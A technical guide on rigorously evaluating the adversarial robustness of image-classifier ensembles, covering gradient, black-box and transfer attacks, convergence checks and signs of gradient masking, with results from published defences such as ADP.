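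Brendel and colleagues tuned every attack's settings before comparing the attacks. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 57.1% under PGD and 57.0% under their attack, which is no practical difference. Their attack cut accuracy from 60.1% to 49.1% on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and from 53.3% to 42.5% on an ImageNet model defended by logit pairing. An evaluator can't tell in advance which case an ensemble will resemble.

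### Connecting an ensemble to the tools

All these attacks require a function that takes an image and returns one set of logits. For an ensemble, that function should contain every member and the combination rule, so that the gradient is that of the prediction users will get. It should also include any scaling of the pixel values. AutoAttack requires values from 0 to 1, but many networks first subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25. If someone applies that scaling before calling the attack and leaves the budget at 8/255, they are testing a budget of about 2/255 in the original pixel scale.

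If the ensemble averages logits, the function returns the average. *E-SMAD* (2026), a recent defence made of several small "student" networks, works this way. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the function should return their logarithm:

$$g_c(x)=\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{m,c}(x)\Big).$$

Tools that expect logits apply softmax to whatever they receive. Applying softmax to *g* returns exactly the averaged probabilities, because softmax undoes the logarithm and the averages already add up to 1. Applying it to the averages instead pushes the probabilities closer together. With ten classes, complete certainty becomes a probability of 0.23, and the cross-entropy loss can only vary between 1.46 and 2.46. The predicted labels stay the same, so the mistake can't be detected from clean accuracy.

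DLR also works poorly when computed from plain probabilities. Suppose the three highest logits of a single network are 20, 10 and 5, with the correct class on top. DLR is −10/15, or −0.667, whether it is computed from the logits or from log probabilities. If the attack raises the second logit from 10 to 11, the loss rises to −0.600. When the function returns plain probabilities, the same change moves DLR only from about −0.99995 to −0.99988, which gives the attack almost no signal to follow.

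Averaging the members' softmax outputs and then taking the logarithm can fail when a very small probability rounds to zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The log-sum-exp function in most machine-learning libraries avoids this by working with log probabilities throughout. Tramèr and colleagues found a bad case of this instability in the defence based on error-correcting codes. Its code applied a sigmoid to each member's output, then a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack's loss added another logarithm. Its developers had reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class, using five random starts and keeping any successful example found along the way reduced it to below 5%.

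An attack can be correctly connected to the ensemble and still be poorly aimed. In a two-class problem, a member's contribution to the gradient of the averaged probability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability for the correct class. If two members are at 0.9999 and a third is at 0.3, the third contributes about 2,100 times as much as either of the others, assuming their logits are equally sensitive to the input. Yet pushing the third to zero still leaves an average of 0.67 and a correct prediction. Attacks that reweight the members try to fix this, but it makes sense to test the ordinary attack first.

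### How ADP fell from 48% to zero

ADP, the defence in which members spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong classes, shows how much attack settings can matter. Pang and colleagues had tested it against a long list of attacks, including PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM). BIM is PGD without the random start, and MIM adds momentum to the updates. All three use the same gradients to increase the same loss, so a defence that stops one is likely to stop the others, and testing against all three adds little to testing against one.

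Two results made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. At a budget of 0.02, ADP had 30.4% robust accuracy, compared with 27.8% for a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model, which seemed unlikely for a method with no adversarial training. BIM also tended to beat PGD, although PGD's random start normally helps if it makes any difference.

The original evaluation had used ten steps of ε/10, so each pixel value could travel at most ε in total. That is just enough to reach the edge of the permitted range from the original image, where BIM starts. From a random point it often isn't, which may be why PGD did worse. Tramèr and colleagues took the released CIFAR-10 ensemble, set an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and strengthened the attack one change at a time:

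| Attack, with changes accumulating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originally reported | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three repeats from different random starts | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added, 20 steps | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The first change accounts for almost half of the fall and takes no extra compute. Ten steps of 0.3ε can move an input by 3ε, which is enough to cross the whole range. The Brendel-Bethge attack started from adversarial examples that PGD had made with a much larger budget of 0.15, then moved them along the boundary until they were within 0.01.

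For the 10% row, running PGD beyond 250 steps did not lower accuracy any further, and Tramèr and colleagues reasonably concluded that it had converged. Yet every remaining image had an adversarial example within the budget that PGD from a single start had missed. The flat curve at 10% could easily have been mistaken for the ensemble's true robust accuracy.

The ADP result doesn't mean that every ensemble will collapse, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and were looking for ways to break them. But to break ADP they needed only more steps, larger steps, repeats and one existing attack of a different kind.

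### AutoAttack practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual starting point. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the standard tool, and RobustBench still ranks models by it. The standard version has the same four attacks as in August 2020, and its public code did not change between May 2024 and September 2025. Some people now trim the suite to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

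A half-point difference may be tolerable when every model in a comparison is tested the same way. But the difference could be larger for ensembles, because the evidence for trimming attacks comes mostly from adversarially trained single networks. On ADP, the difference between 50 and 250 steps was ten points. An evaluator with little compute would do better to run the full attack on 1,000 images than a shortened one on all 10,000.

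In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the fixed suite because AutoAttack has no setting for compute and doesn't show how far its result is from the lowest accuracy other attacks could reach. They start with a large pool of attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest perturbation, and pick the combination that does best within a chosen number of forward and backward passes. Of 13 models not used in the selection, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under ℓ2 with 4,000 passes per image, and on up to ten under ℓ∞. Some attacks in the pool stopped improving after 100 to 200 passes, so giving every attack the same number of passes wastes compute. Their comparison point is the best result from a finite pool, so it could be well above the true robust accuracy.

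Researchers also keep proposing new losses. The attack in *SDM*, by Liu and colleagues, first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers those of the weaker wrong classes so that the strongest wrong class can overtake the correct one. They report better results than earlier gradient attacks, including APGD. Because AutoAttack judges success from a single prediction, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, changed how it selects examples for models with random outputs. None of these proposals has replaced the standard suite, but any of them could serve as an additional check on an ensemble.

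### When to stop

The practical rule is to keep raising the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts until accuracy stops falling. For PGD, the step sizes Croce and Hein used in their comparison (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) are a sensible range. After finding the best one, the evaluator can double the number of steps until a doubling breaks no more images, and then do the same with restarts. An image counts as broken if any run breaks it. Because every run uses the same images, even a drop of 0.2 percentage points on a set of 1,000 means two more real failures, not sampling noise.

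APGD sets its checkpoints according to the planned length of the run, so continuing a finished 100-step run is not the same as running 200 steps. With more steps planned, it explores for longer, and its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. An evaluator should therefore start each longer run from scratch and compare only the final results.

Each attack setting, such as the number of steps or restarts, needs its own convergence test. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reported that raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence. An outside evaluator then used 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 of the test images and got 52.9%. AutoAttack later gave 54.92% on the full test set, with far fewer runs per image but a wider choice of losses and targets. *Understanding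 Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that restarts still matter on newer architectures, as three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on vision transformers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Melis and colleagues found that a random start made almost no difference to AutoAttack, but they compared one random start with one fixed start, so their result is weak evidence about the value of several.

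Once the results have levelled off for all three settings, the last step is to change the attack method. Switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR takes one line of code, and the Brendel-Bethge attack can be limited to the images that survive. A plot of accuracy against the number of steps lets readers judge convergence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes this plot, along with a check that each of AutoAttack's gradient attacks does better than Square.

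That check is useful because an attack can converge without having worked. If masking leaves a model with gradients of zero, accuracy stops falling at the first step, and running a thousand more steps only makes the attack look more fully converged. On the network with obfuscated gradients that Melis and colleagues tested, the gradient attacks had a combined success rate of 75.6%. Adding Square, which doesn't use gradients, raised it to 86.5%.

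## Running black-box attacks: queries and transfer

A black-box attack can model a realistic attacker who can send images to a service but cannot see its weights. It can also check a white-box attack, which it should not beat. If it does, the gradients were probably misleading. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, contrast neural networks with cryptography, where a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less. This does not hold for neural networks, because gradient masking can stop a white-box attack without affecting a black-box one.

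A black-box attack can simulate a real attacker or check the white-box attack, and the two uses call for different settings. A simulated attacker should get only the information and the number of queries that the real service allows. When the attack is a check, the evaluator has full access to the model and should give the attack exact class scores, a large query budget and several restarts.

### Attacks that use class scores

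Score-based attacks send the model an altered image, read the score of each class and use the scores to choose the next alteration. Square, the fourth part of AutoAttack, comes from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). Under an ℓ∞ budget it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel of each stripe to +ε or −ε at random. It then repeats a simple step:

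1. Pick a square patch at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, move the whole patch to either +ε or −ε from the original image.
3. Query the model, and keep the change only if the margin has fallen.

The attack stops when the margin becomes negative. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD's steps do. In the ImageNet tests, they started at 5% of the image's area and halved in area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of the 10,000 iterations. On a 224 × 224 image, the side of the patch shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. The starting area is the only setting to tune, and it matters on defended models. Andriushchenko and colleagues started at 80% on adversarially trained MNIST networks.

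Square patches work well because convolutional networks scan an image with small square filters. On a ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with square patches and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. On three ordinary ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, the attack failed on no more than 0.3% of images. For one of the three, the median was one query, so the initial stripes were usually enough.

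Defended models take far more queries to attack. On a widely used adversarially trained MNIST network, 50 black-box runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries for each image that survived, reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result. But on the same network under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy, while a single Square run of 10,000 queries left 2.4%. Using only PGD would have overstated robustness by more than 33 points.

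Other score-based attacks estimate the gradient and then run PGD with the estimate. The finite-difference method moves one input value at a time by a small amount *h* in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is 1 at position *i* and 0 elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. Boytsov and colleagues reduced this by moving a whole block of values together and dividing the result by the number of values in the block. With blocks of 16 values, for example, a gradient takes 384 queries.

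Natural evolution strategies (NES) uses random directions instead of single pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, draw *K* random directions *u<sub>k</sub>* from a Gaussian distribution and compute

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2K\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[L(x+\sigma u_k)-L(x-\sigma u_k)\big]\,u_k .$$

Each bracket measures how steeply the loss rises along one direction, so steeper directions get more weight in the sum. With *K* = 50, each gradient estimate takes 100 queries, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows 100 PGD steps. The estimate is noisy, but PGD only needs a roughly correct direction.

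Finite differences and NES are weaker checks for gradient masking than Square because they estimate the same local gradient that the defence may have made useless. Square compares images that are much further apart, so a small flat region around the original image affects it less.

A majority vote makes an ensemble harder to attack with all of these methods. If the only scores available are vote counts, the correct class in a three-member ensemble can score only 0, 1, 2 or 3. Most patches don't change that count, so Square rejects them. When the attack is used as a check, the evaluator can run it on the members' averaged logits and use the vote only to decide whether the attack has succeeded.

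### Attacks that use only the predicted label

Decision-based attacks need only the final label, so they suit a voting ensemble. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original. At each iteration, it takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small step towards it. The attack keeps the new image only if the model still misclassifies it.

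The attack adjusts the lengths of its sideways and inward steps as it goes. If roughly half of the sideways steps stay on the misclassified side, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and the sideways step length is about right. If far fewer do, the step is too long. The attack has converged when the inward step length is close to zero.

On undefended networks, the Boundary Attack found perturbations close in size to those from attacks with full gradient access, without using gradients itself. On a CIFAR-10 network, its median squared ℓ2 distance per input value was 5.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, compared with 7.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings. On ImageNet networks, the gradient attack DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack did.

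The drawback is the number of queries, partly because the walk throws away every step that lands on the correctly classified side. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, learns from those steps too. It first runs a binary search between a misclassified image and the original to find a point *x<sub>t</sub>* on the boundary. There it tries *B* small random perturbations and computes

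$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the perturbed image and −1 if it does not. The average points away from the correctly classified region. The attack jumps in that direction, shortening the jump if necessary so that the image stays misclassified, and then searches back towards the original for a new boundary point. According to the comparison *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJump succeeds more often than the Boundary Attack and finds smaller perturbations.

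The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both minimise the size of the perturbation, so the evaluator compares the final distance with the budget, as with FAB. The Boundary Attack works only with ℓ2 distance, while HopSkipJump also has an ℓ∞ version. Any query attack can fail on an ensemble that makes random choices, because the same image may get different answers.

### How many queries, and how to report them

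The information in each answer largely determines how many queries an attack needs. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network with a budget of 0.05, aiming at one particular wrong class for each image, and got these results:

| What each query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
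| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial image service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions at the time, so a typical label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 for a single image. Later attacks and attacks that accept any wrong label need fewer queries, but an evaluation should still state what each query returns, because attacks that see only labels can need so many.

A success rate at one query budget doesn't show how success changes with the budget. Score-based attacks on ImageNet are usually limited to 10,000 queries. The attack in the table's first row would have succeeded on fewer than half of the images under that limit, because the median successful attack took 11,550 queries.

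Average query counts can also mislead, because researchers usually compute them over successful attacks only. On one ImageNet network under an ℓ2 budget, Square averaged 1,100 queries and a competitor, SimBA-DCT, averaged 651. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square on 7.1%, so Square's average included many harder cases. On the images that all the compared attacks broke, Square averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

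It is better to plot accuracy against the number of queries, with queries on a logarithmic scale, and to report it at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and, if compute allows, 100,000 queries. If the curve is still falling at the right-hand edge, the attack has not converged. The total should include queries from restarts. Counting queries is right for modelling an attacker, but compute should be compared in passes through the ensemble's members.

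### Choosing surrogates for a transfer attack

A transfer attack may need no queries. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, submits the resulting images to the target and counts the errors. The white-box attack should run for its full number of steps. If it stops at the first success, the image lies just across the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place.

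The result depends on the surrogate at least as much as on the target, so a fair test of an ensemble needs several:

- **An undefended single model.** This is the weakest choice, but many papers use it, so it allows comparisons.
- **An undefended ensemble** with the same architecture and number of members. It shows whether the defence resists an attacker who simply trains more networks.
- **The same defence, retrained from another random seed.** An attacker who has read the paper can build this surrogate by running the published training code.

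The retrained copy matters most, because a defence can change which patterns its members use. Examples from an undefended network may then fail only because they exploit patterns that the defended members don't use. A second copy of the defence has probably learned much the same patterns as the first. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks from different seeds and found that they shared most of their weaknesses. A diversity term separates the members within an ensemble, but it doesn't separate the ensemble from its retrained copy.

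Choosing the most robust available model as the surrogate does not reliably produce examples that transfer well. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and tested how well examples made on them transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, which the paper treats as no relationship. A correlation of 0.5 is not negligible, but because the sign varied, an evaluator can't use the ranking to choose a surrogate. Evaluators can instead use all the available surrogates and count an image as broken if an example from any of them fools the target.

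The average success rate should exclude the surrogates. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports a benchmark of the basic attack using four convolutional networks together as surrogates, with a mean success rate of 66.8% over 13 targets. Those four networks were also among the targets, and the attack succeeded on them at least 99.4% of the time. Without them, the mean is 52.2%.

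### Why several surrogates work better than one

To attack several surrogates at once, the attacker usually combines their logits with weights *w<sub>m</sub>* and raises the cross-entropy loss of the result:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{CE}\Big(\sum_{m} w_m\, z_m(x+\delta),\ y\Big).$$

A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one surrogate has little effect on the others, so searching against several surrogates at once tends to find weaknesses they share. Those weaknesses are also the most likely to exist in a model the attacker has never seen. But surrogates that are too similar also share quirks, and the search does not separate those from general weaknesses.

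Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much variety helps. They made adversarial examples from ImageNet-style images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 value, and tested them on three convolutional networks and three vision transformers. The figures are average success rates:

| Surrogates | On convolutional networks | On transformers |
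|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 87.5% | 44.0% |
| Four convolutional networks | 91.4% | 51.6% |
| Four transformers | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Two of each | 85.8% | 83.4% |

Adding a fourth convolutional network to the surrogates raised attack success on transformers by 7.6 points. Replacing two of the four convolutional networks with transformers raised it by another 31.8 points but lowered success on convolutional targets by 5.6 points. Using only convolutional surrogates to attack an ensemble of transformers would therefore make the ensemble look much more robust than it is.

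These results use Tang and colleagues' method, which attacks one surrogate at a time in random order and adjusts the weights during the attack. Simple averaging is weaker but still useful. In a separate test with two surrogates of each type and more targets, averaging reached 81.8% on convolutional networks and 78.5% on transformers, compared with 90.8% and 88.4% for their method.

In more recent work, adding surrogates also improved transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) increased the number of surrogates from four to six and then eight, and the average success rate over 17 targets rose for every attack it compared. The larger sets also included new architectures, so some of the gain may come from variety. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) found a similar pattern outside image classification. Attacks on language models that accept images succeeded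 81.4% of the time with three surrogates and 60.0% with one.

### ADP against a surrogate trained on its own answers

An attacker who can query the target can also train a surrogate to imitate it. Mahmood and colleagues used this approach on nine defences, including ADP and the ensemble based on error-correcting codes. They retrained ADP with three ResNet-56 members and compared it with a single undefended ResNet-56. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.3% for ADP and 92.8% for the undefended model.

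The simulated attacker holds some of the training images, discards their labels and asks the target to label them, receiving only the predicted class for each. The attacker trains a small convolutional network, the surrogate, on these labels, then makes a new version of every image by moving it a short way along the sign of the surrogate's gradient. This doubles the set and places the new images where they reveal more about the target's boundaries. The target then labels the new images, and the process continues for four rounds. Starting from all 50,000 training images, the final round uses 400,000 labelled images. This takes many queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then attack any number of images.

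Mahmood and colleagues ran six standard attacks on each surrogate. The strongest against the undefended network was MIM, the version of PGD with momentum, aimed at any wrong class. The table shows the share of its adversarial examples that each target still classified correctly:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended network | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| All training images, original labels, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
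| 1% of training images, labels from the target | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 22.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 17.6% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 14.7% |

On CIFAR-10, ADP was no better than a single ordinary network against attacks from a surrogate trained on the original labels, and 6 to 22 points worse when the surrogate was trained on the target's answers. The two were about equal on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Mahmood and colleagues say they cannot explain ADP's poor result on CIFAR-10. One possibility is that the ensemble's averaged decisions are smoother and so easier for a small network to copy. The experiment also lacks an undefended three-member ensemble, so it is unclear whether the diversity term or the averaging made ADP worse.

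Even so, this test gives no support for the claim that ADP is useful when its weights are secret, which someone could still have made after Tramèr and colleagues reduced its white-box accuracy to zero. The ensemble based on error-correcting codes also did slightly worse than the undefended network, with 22.9% in the strongest setting.

Another ensemble in the study, BUZz, did far better. Each of its members applies its own secret, fixed transformation to the image, and the ensemble answers only if all members agree. With eight members it withstood 92.6% of the same MIM examples, but its clean accuracy was 17 points below the undefended network's. An attack on BUZz also counts as a failure whenever the ensemble refuses to answer, so its figure isn't directly comparable to ADP's. A fair comparison would report refusals separately, for both clean and attacked images.

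### Low transfer between members

DVERGE (2020) and TRS (2021) both measured how often adversarial examples made on one member fooled another, and also attacked the finished ensemble with examples from separately trained surrogates. The tests between members show whether training made the members different, but an ensemble can have low transfer between its members and still have no white-box robustness.

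A small example shows why. Suppose that an ensemble has three members and two classes, and that each member relies on a different pixel. When the attacker shifts that pixel by δ<sub>m</sub>, member *m*'s margin becomes

$$1-\frac{2\,\delta_m}{\varepsilon}.$$

An attack on the first member shifts that member's pixel by ε and brings its margin to −1. The other two margins stay at 1, so the adversarial example doesn't transfer to either of those members, and the ensemble still classifies it correctly whether it averages logits or takes a vote. The transfer rate between any two members is 0%.

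By contrast, an attacker who optimises against all three members together can make every margin negative. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can shift all three pixels by ε, which lowers every margin to −1, so the members' differences give no protection. An ℓ2 budget must cover all three shifts, which leaves about 0.58ε for each pixel, but that still lowers every margin to about −0.15.

Differences between members can help under an ℓ2 budget if the members are less sensitive. With 1.5 in place of 2 in the formula, an attack on one member would still fool that member, but the best attack on all three would leave an average margin of 0.13. An ensemble that averages logits would therefore still classify the input correctly, but a majority vote would fail because the attacker could use the whole budget on two members and bring both of their margins to −0.06.

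## Testing whether the ensemble hides its gradients

When a converged gradient attack fails on half the images, the ensemble may be robust, or its gradients may be useless for finding adversarial examples that exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

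Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design rather than by something the network happened to learn. A non-differentiable step or numerical problems can make a gradient missing or wrong, randomness can change it with every draw, and a very long computation can make it vanish or explode. All of this can happen in an ensemble, and combining outputs can cause gradient problems even when every member has good gradients on its own.

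### How combining models masks gradients

Averaging probabilities lets the least certain members dominate the gradient, as mentioned earlier, because softmax is nearly flat for the confident ones. Suppose there are two classes and three members, with margins of 10, 10 and −1. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), so the ensemble's probability for the correct class is

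$$P=\tfrac13\big[\sigma(10)+\sigma(10)+\sigma(-1)\big]\approx\tfrac13\,(0.99995+0.99995+0.269)=0.756,$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x P=\tfrac13\sum_{m}\sigma(z_m)\,\big(1-\sigma(z_m)\big)\,\nabla_x z_m ,$$

where *z<sub>m</sub>* is member *m*'s margin. The sigmoid's slope is about 0.000045 at a margin of 10 and 0.197 at −1. The member that is already fooled gets over 4,000 times the weight of either of the others. Under an ℓ∞ budget PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this one member decides the direction of nearly every pixel. Yet pushing its probability all the way to zero leaves the average at 0.67, which is still correct. To break the ensemble, the attacker must also bring one of the confident members down to about 0.5, and the gradient contains almost no information about how to do that.

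A long attack can sometimes overcome this imbalance. The sigmoid is symmetric, so once the third member's margin falls below −10, its slope is smaller than the others' and the attack mainly lowers their margins instead. That takes many steps, and the attack may not have enough, which may be part of why ADP held up against ten steps of PGD but not against hundreds. Averaging logits avoids the imbalance because it gives every member's margin the same weight. Attacks such as MORA correct it by reweighting the members.

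Members' gradients can also cancel. If raising a pixel lowers one member's margin by 1.00 per unit and raises another's by 0.99, the average margin falls by only 0.005 per unit. That gradient is correct, since a small change to the pixel barely affects the ensemble at that point. It becomes misleading when the members' gradients change a short distance away, so that a larger step would have a large effect. Attacks that use only the gradient's sign make this worse, because they move the pixel as far for a gradient of 0.005 as for a gradient of 5.

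Voting gives an attack no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues handle such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a vote, the average of the members' probabilities is a natural approximation. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. When they used the approximation in the forward pass too, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

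The last cause is rounding. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, look at the main part of the cross-entropy gradient for a correctly classified image,

$$(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x\big(z_{(2)}-z_y\big),$$

where *z*<sub>(2)</sub> is the second-highest logit. The factor 1 − *p<sub>y</sub>* shrinks exponentially as the gap between the two highest logits grows, while the precision of the arithmetic stays fixed. In 32-bit arithmetic the rounding error can reach 2<sup>−23</sup>, or about 0.00000012. With two classes, a gap of 16 already makes 1 − *p<sub>y</sub>* about that small. Their remedy is to divide the logits by the gap before computing the loss, then multiply by a constant chosen to minimise the worst-case error. They report stronger attacks with this loss than with cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner or DLR on MNIST,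 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found this problem in ordinary, undefended networks trained to detect marks in the bubbles on scanned ballots. For one marked image, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability should then be about 3 × 10<sup>−43</sup>, but the computer rounded it to zero. The right class got a probability of exactly 1 and the gradient was exactly 0, so PGD had no direction in which to change the image. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a non-zero gradient. In an ensemble that averages probabilities, a member as confident as in the first case would contribute nothing to the computed gradient.

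An evaluator can quickly check for saturation by dividing the logits by a constant inside the attack, as long as the resulting images are tested on the unmodified ensemble. If the attack improves, numerical problems were weakening it, and even a modest improvement is reason to look for a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a single network whose highest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. Rescaling reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%, but a loss written for that defence then reduced it to below 0.5%.

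### Comparing attacks that should differ in strength

A multi-step attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) should make the ensemble misclassify more images than the usual single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε. If accuracy is lower under FGSM than under PGD, the gradients are probably leading PGD to points where it gets stuck.

ADP passed this test because FGSM did worse than the multi-step attacks, but the ensemble's robust accuracy turned out to be zero. The comparison also can't detect a gradient of exactly zero, because then neither attack changes the image, except through PGD's random start.

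The comparison between white-box and black-box attacks works the same way. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if the black-box attack Square finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) warns that this flag won't catch every flawed evaluation, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more compute. If both attacks are weak, the white-box one can still find the lower robust accuracy, and the evaluation isn't flagged.

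Random sampling is a cruder version of the same test. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them fools the model on an image that PGD failed to break, something is wrong with the PGD attack. Comparing results image by image helps because a white-box attack can break more images in total and still miss a group that Square breaks easily.

### Raising the budget until the attack must succeed

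With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 allows the attacker to turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so robust accuracy can be at most 10% on a test set with ten equally sized classes. If the measured accuracy is above the limit at either budget, the attack missed adversarial examples.

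Measured accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes everything a smaller one allows. The ballot classifiers violated both rules. The table shows accuracy under APGD for two networks trained on the harder of the two greyscale data sets, first with cross-entropy and then with the difference between the two logits as the loss:

| Budget | VGG-16, cross-entropy | VGG-16, logit difference | ResNet-20, cross-entropy | ResNet-20, logit difference |
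|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 49.2% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 45.3% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

For VGG-16, cross-entropy gave almost the same results as the logit difference up to 64/255, then failed badly at the largest budget. For ResNet-20, it was wrong even at the smallest budget. An evaluator who tested only at 4/255 would have reported 16.8% when the true figure was zero, with no obvious sign of the error.

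Masking doesn't always mean that the accuracy measured at a small budget is badly wrong, though. Mahmood and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 on the easier ballot images. At a budget of 255/255, it kept 100% accuracy when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, which is impossible for a correct attack, and fell to 0% when the attack used the logit difference. But at 16/255, accuracy was still 99.5% with the logit difference.

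Pintor and colleagues ran attacks with no limit on the perturbation against six published robust classifiers, most of them available through RobustBench. The attacks failed on at least two of ten images for each classifier, and the researchers judged all six evaluations unreliable. That judgment seems too strong to me for the 8/255 results, since gradients can fail far from the original image and still be useful close to it.

 

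An ensemble can mask its gradients at small perturbations even if an unbounded attack produces recognisable features. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied an ensemble that combines predictions from several layers of one network, run on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack starting from a blank image could draw recognisable features of the target class. When perturbations were limited to 8/255, gradient masking still badly weakened the standard attacks.

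### Why a clean checklist proves little

The comparisons with single-step, black-box and random attacks, together with the two rules about large budgets, cover the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. They cautioned that the list might not catch every case, but defence papers often treat a clean result as proof that gradients are not obfuscated. *MPD-SGR* (2025), on spiking neural networks, concludes from five such tests that there is no obfuscation, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* argues similarly.

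*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, and its developers had reported none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adding the noise raised that to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise, so the whole apparent gain came from noisy gradients.

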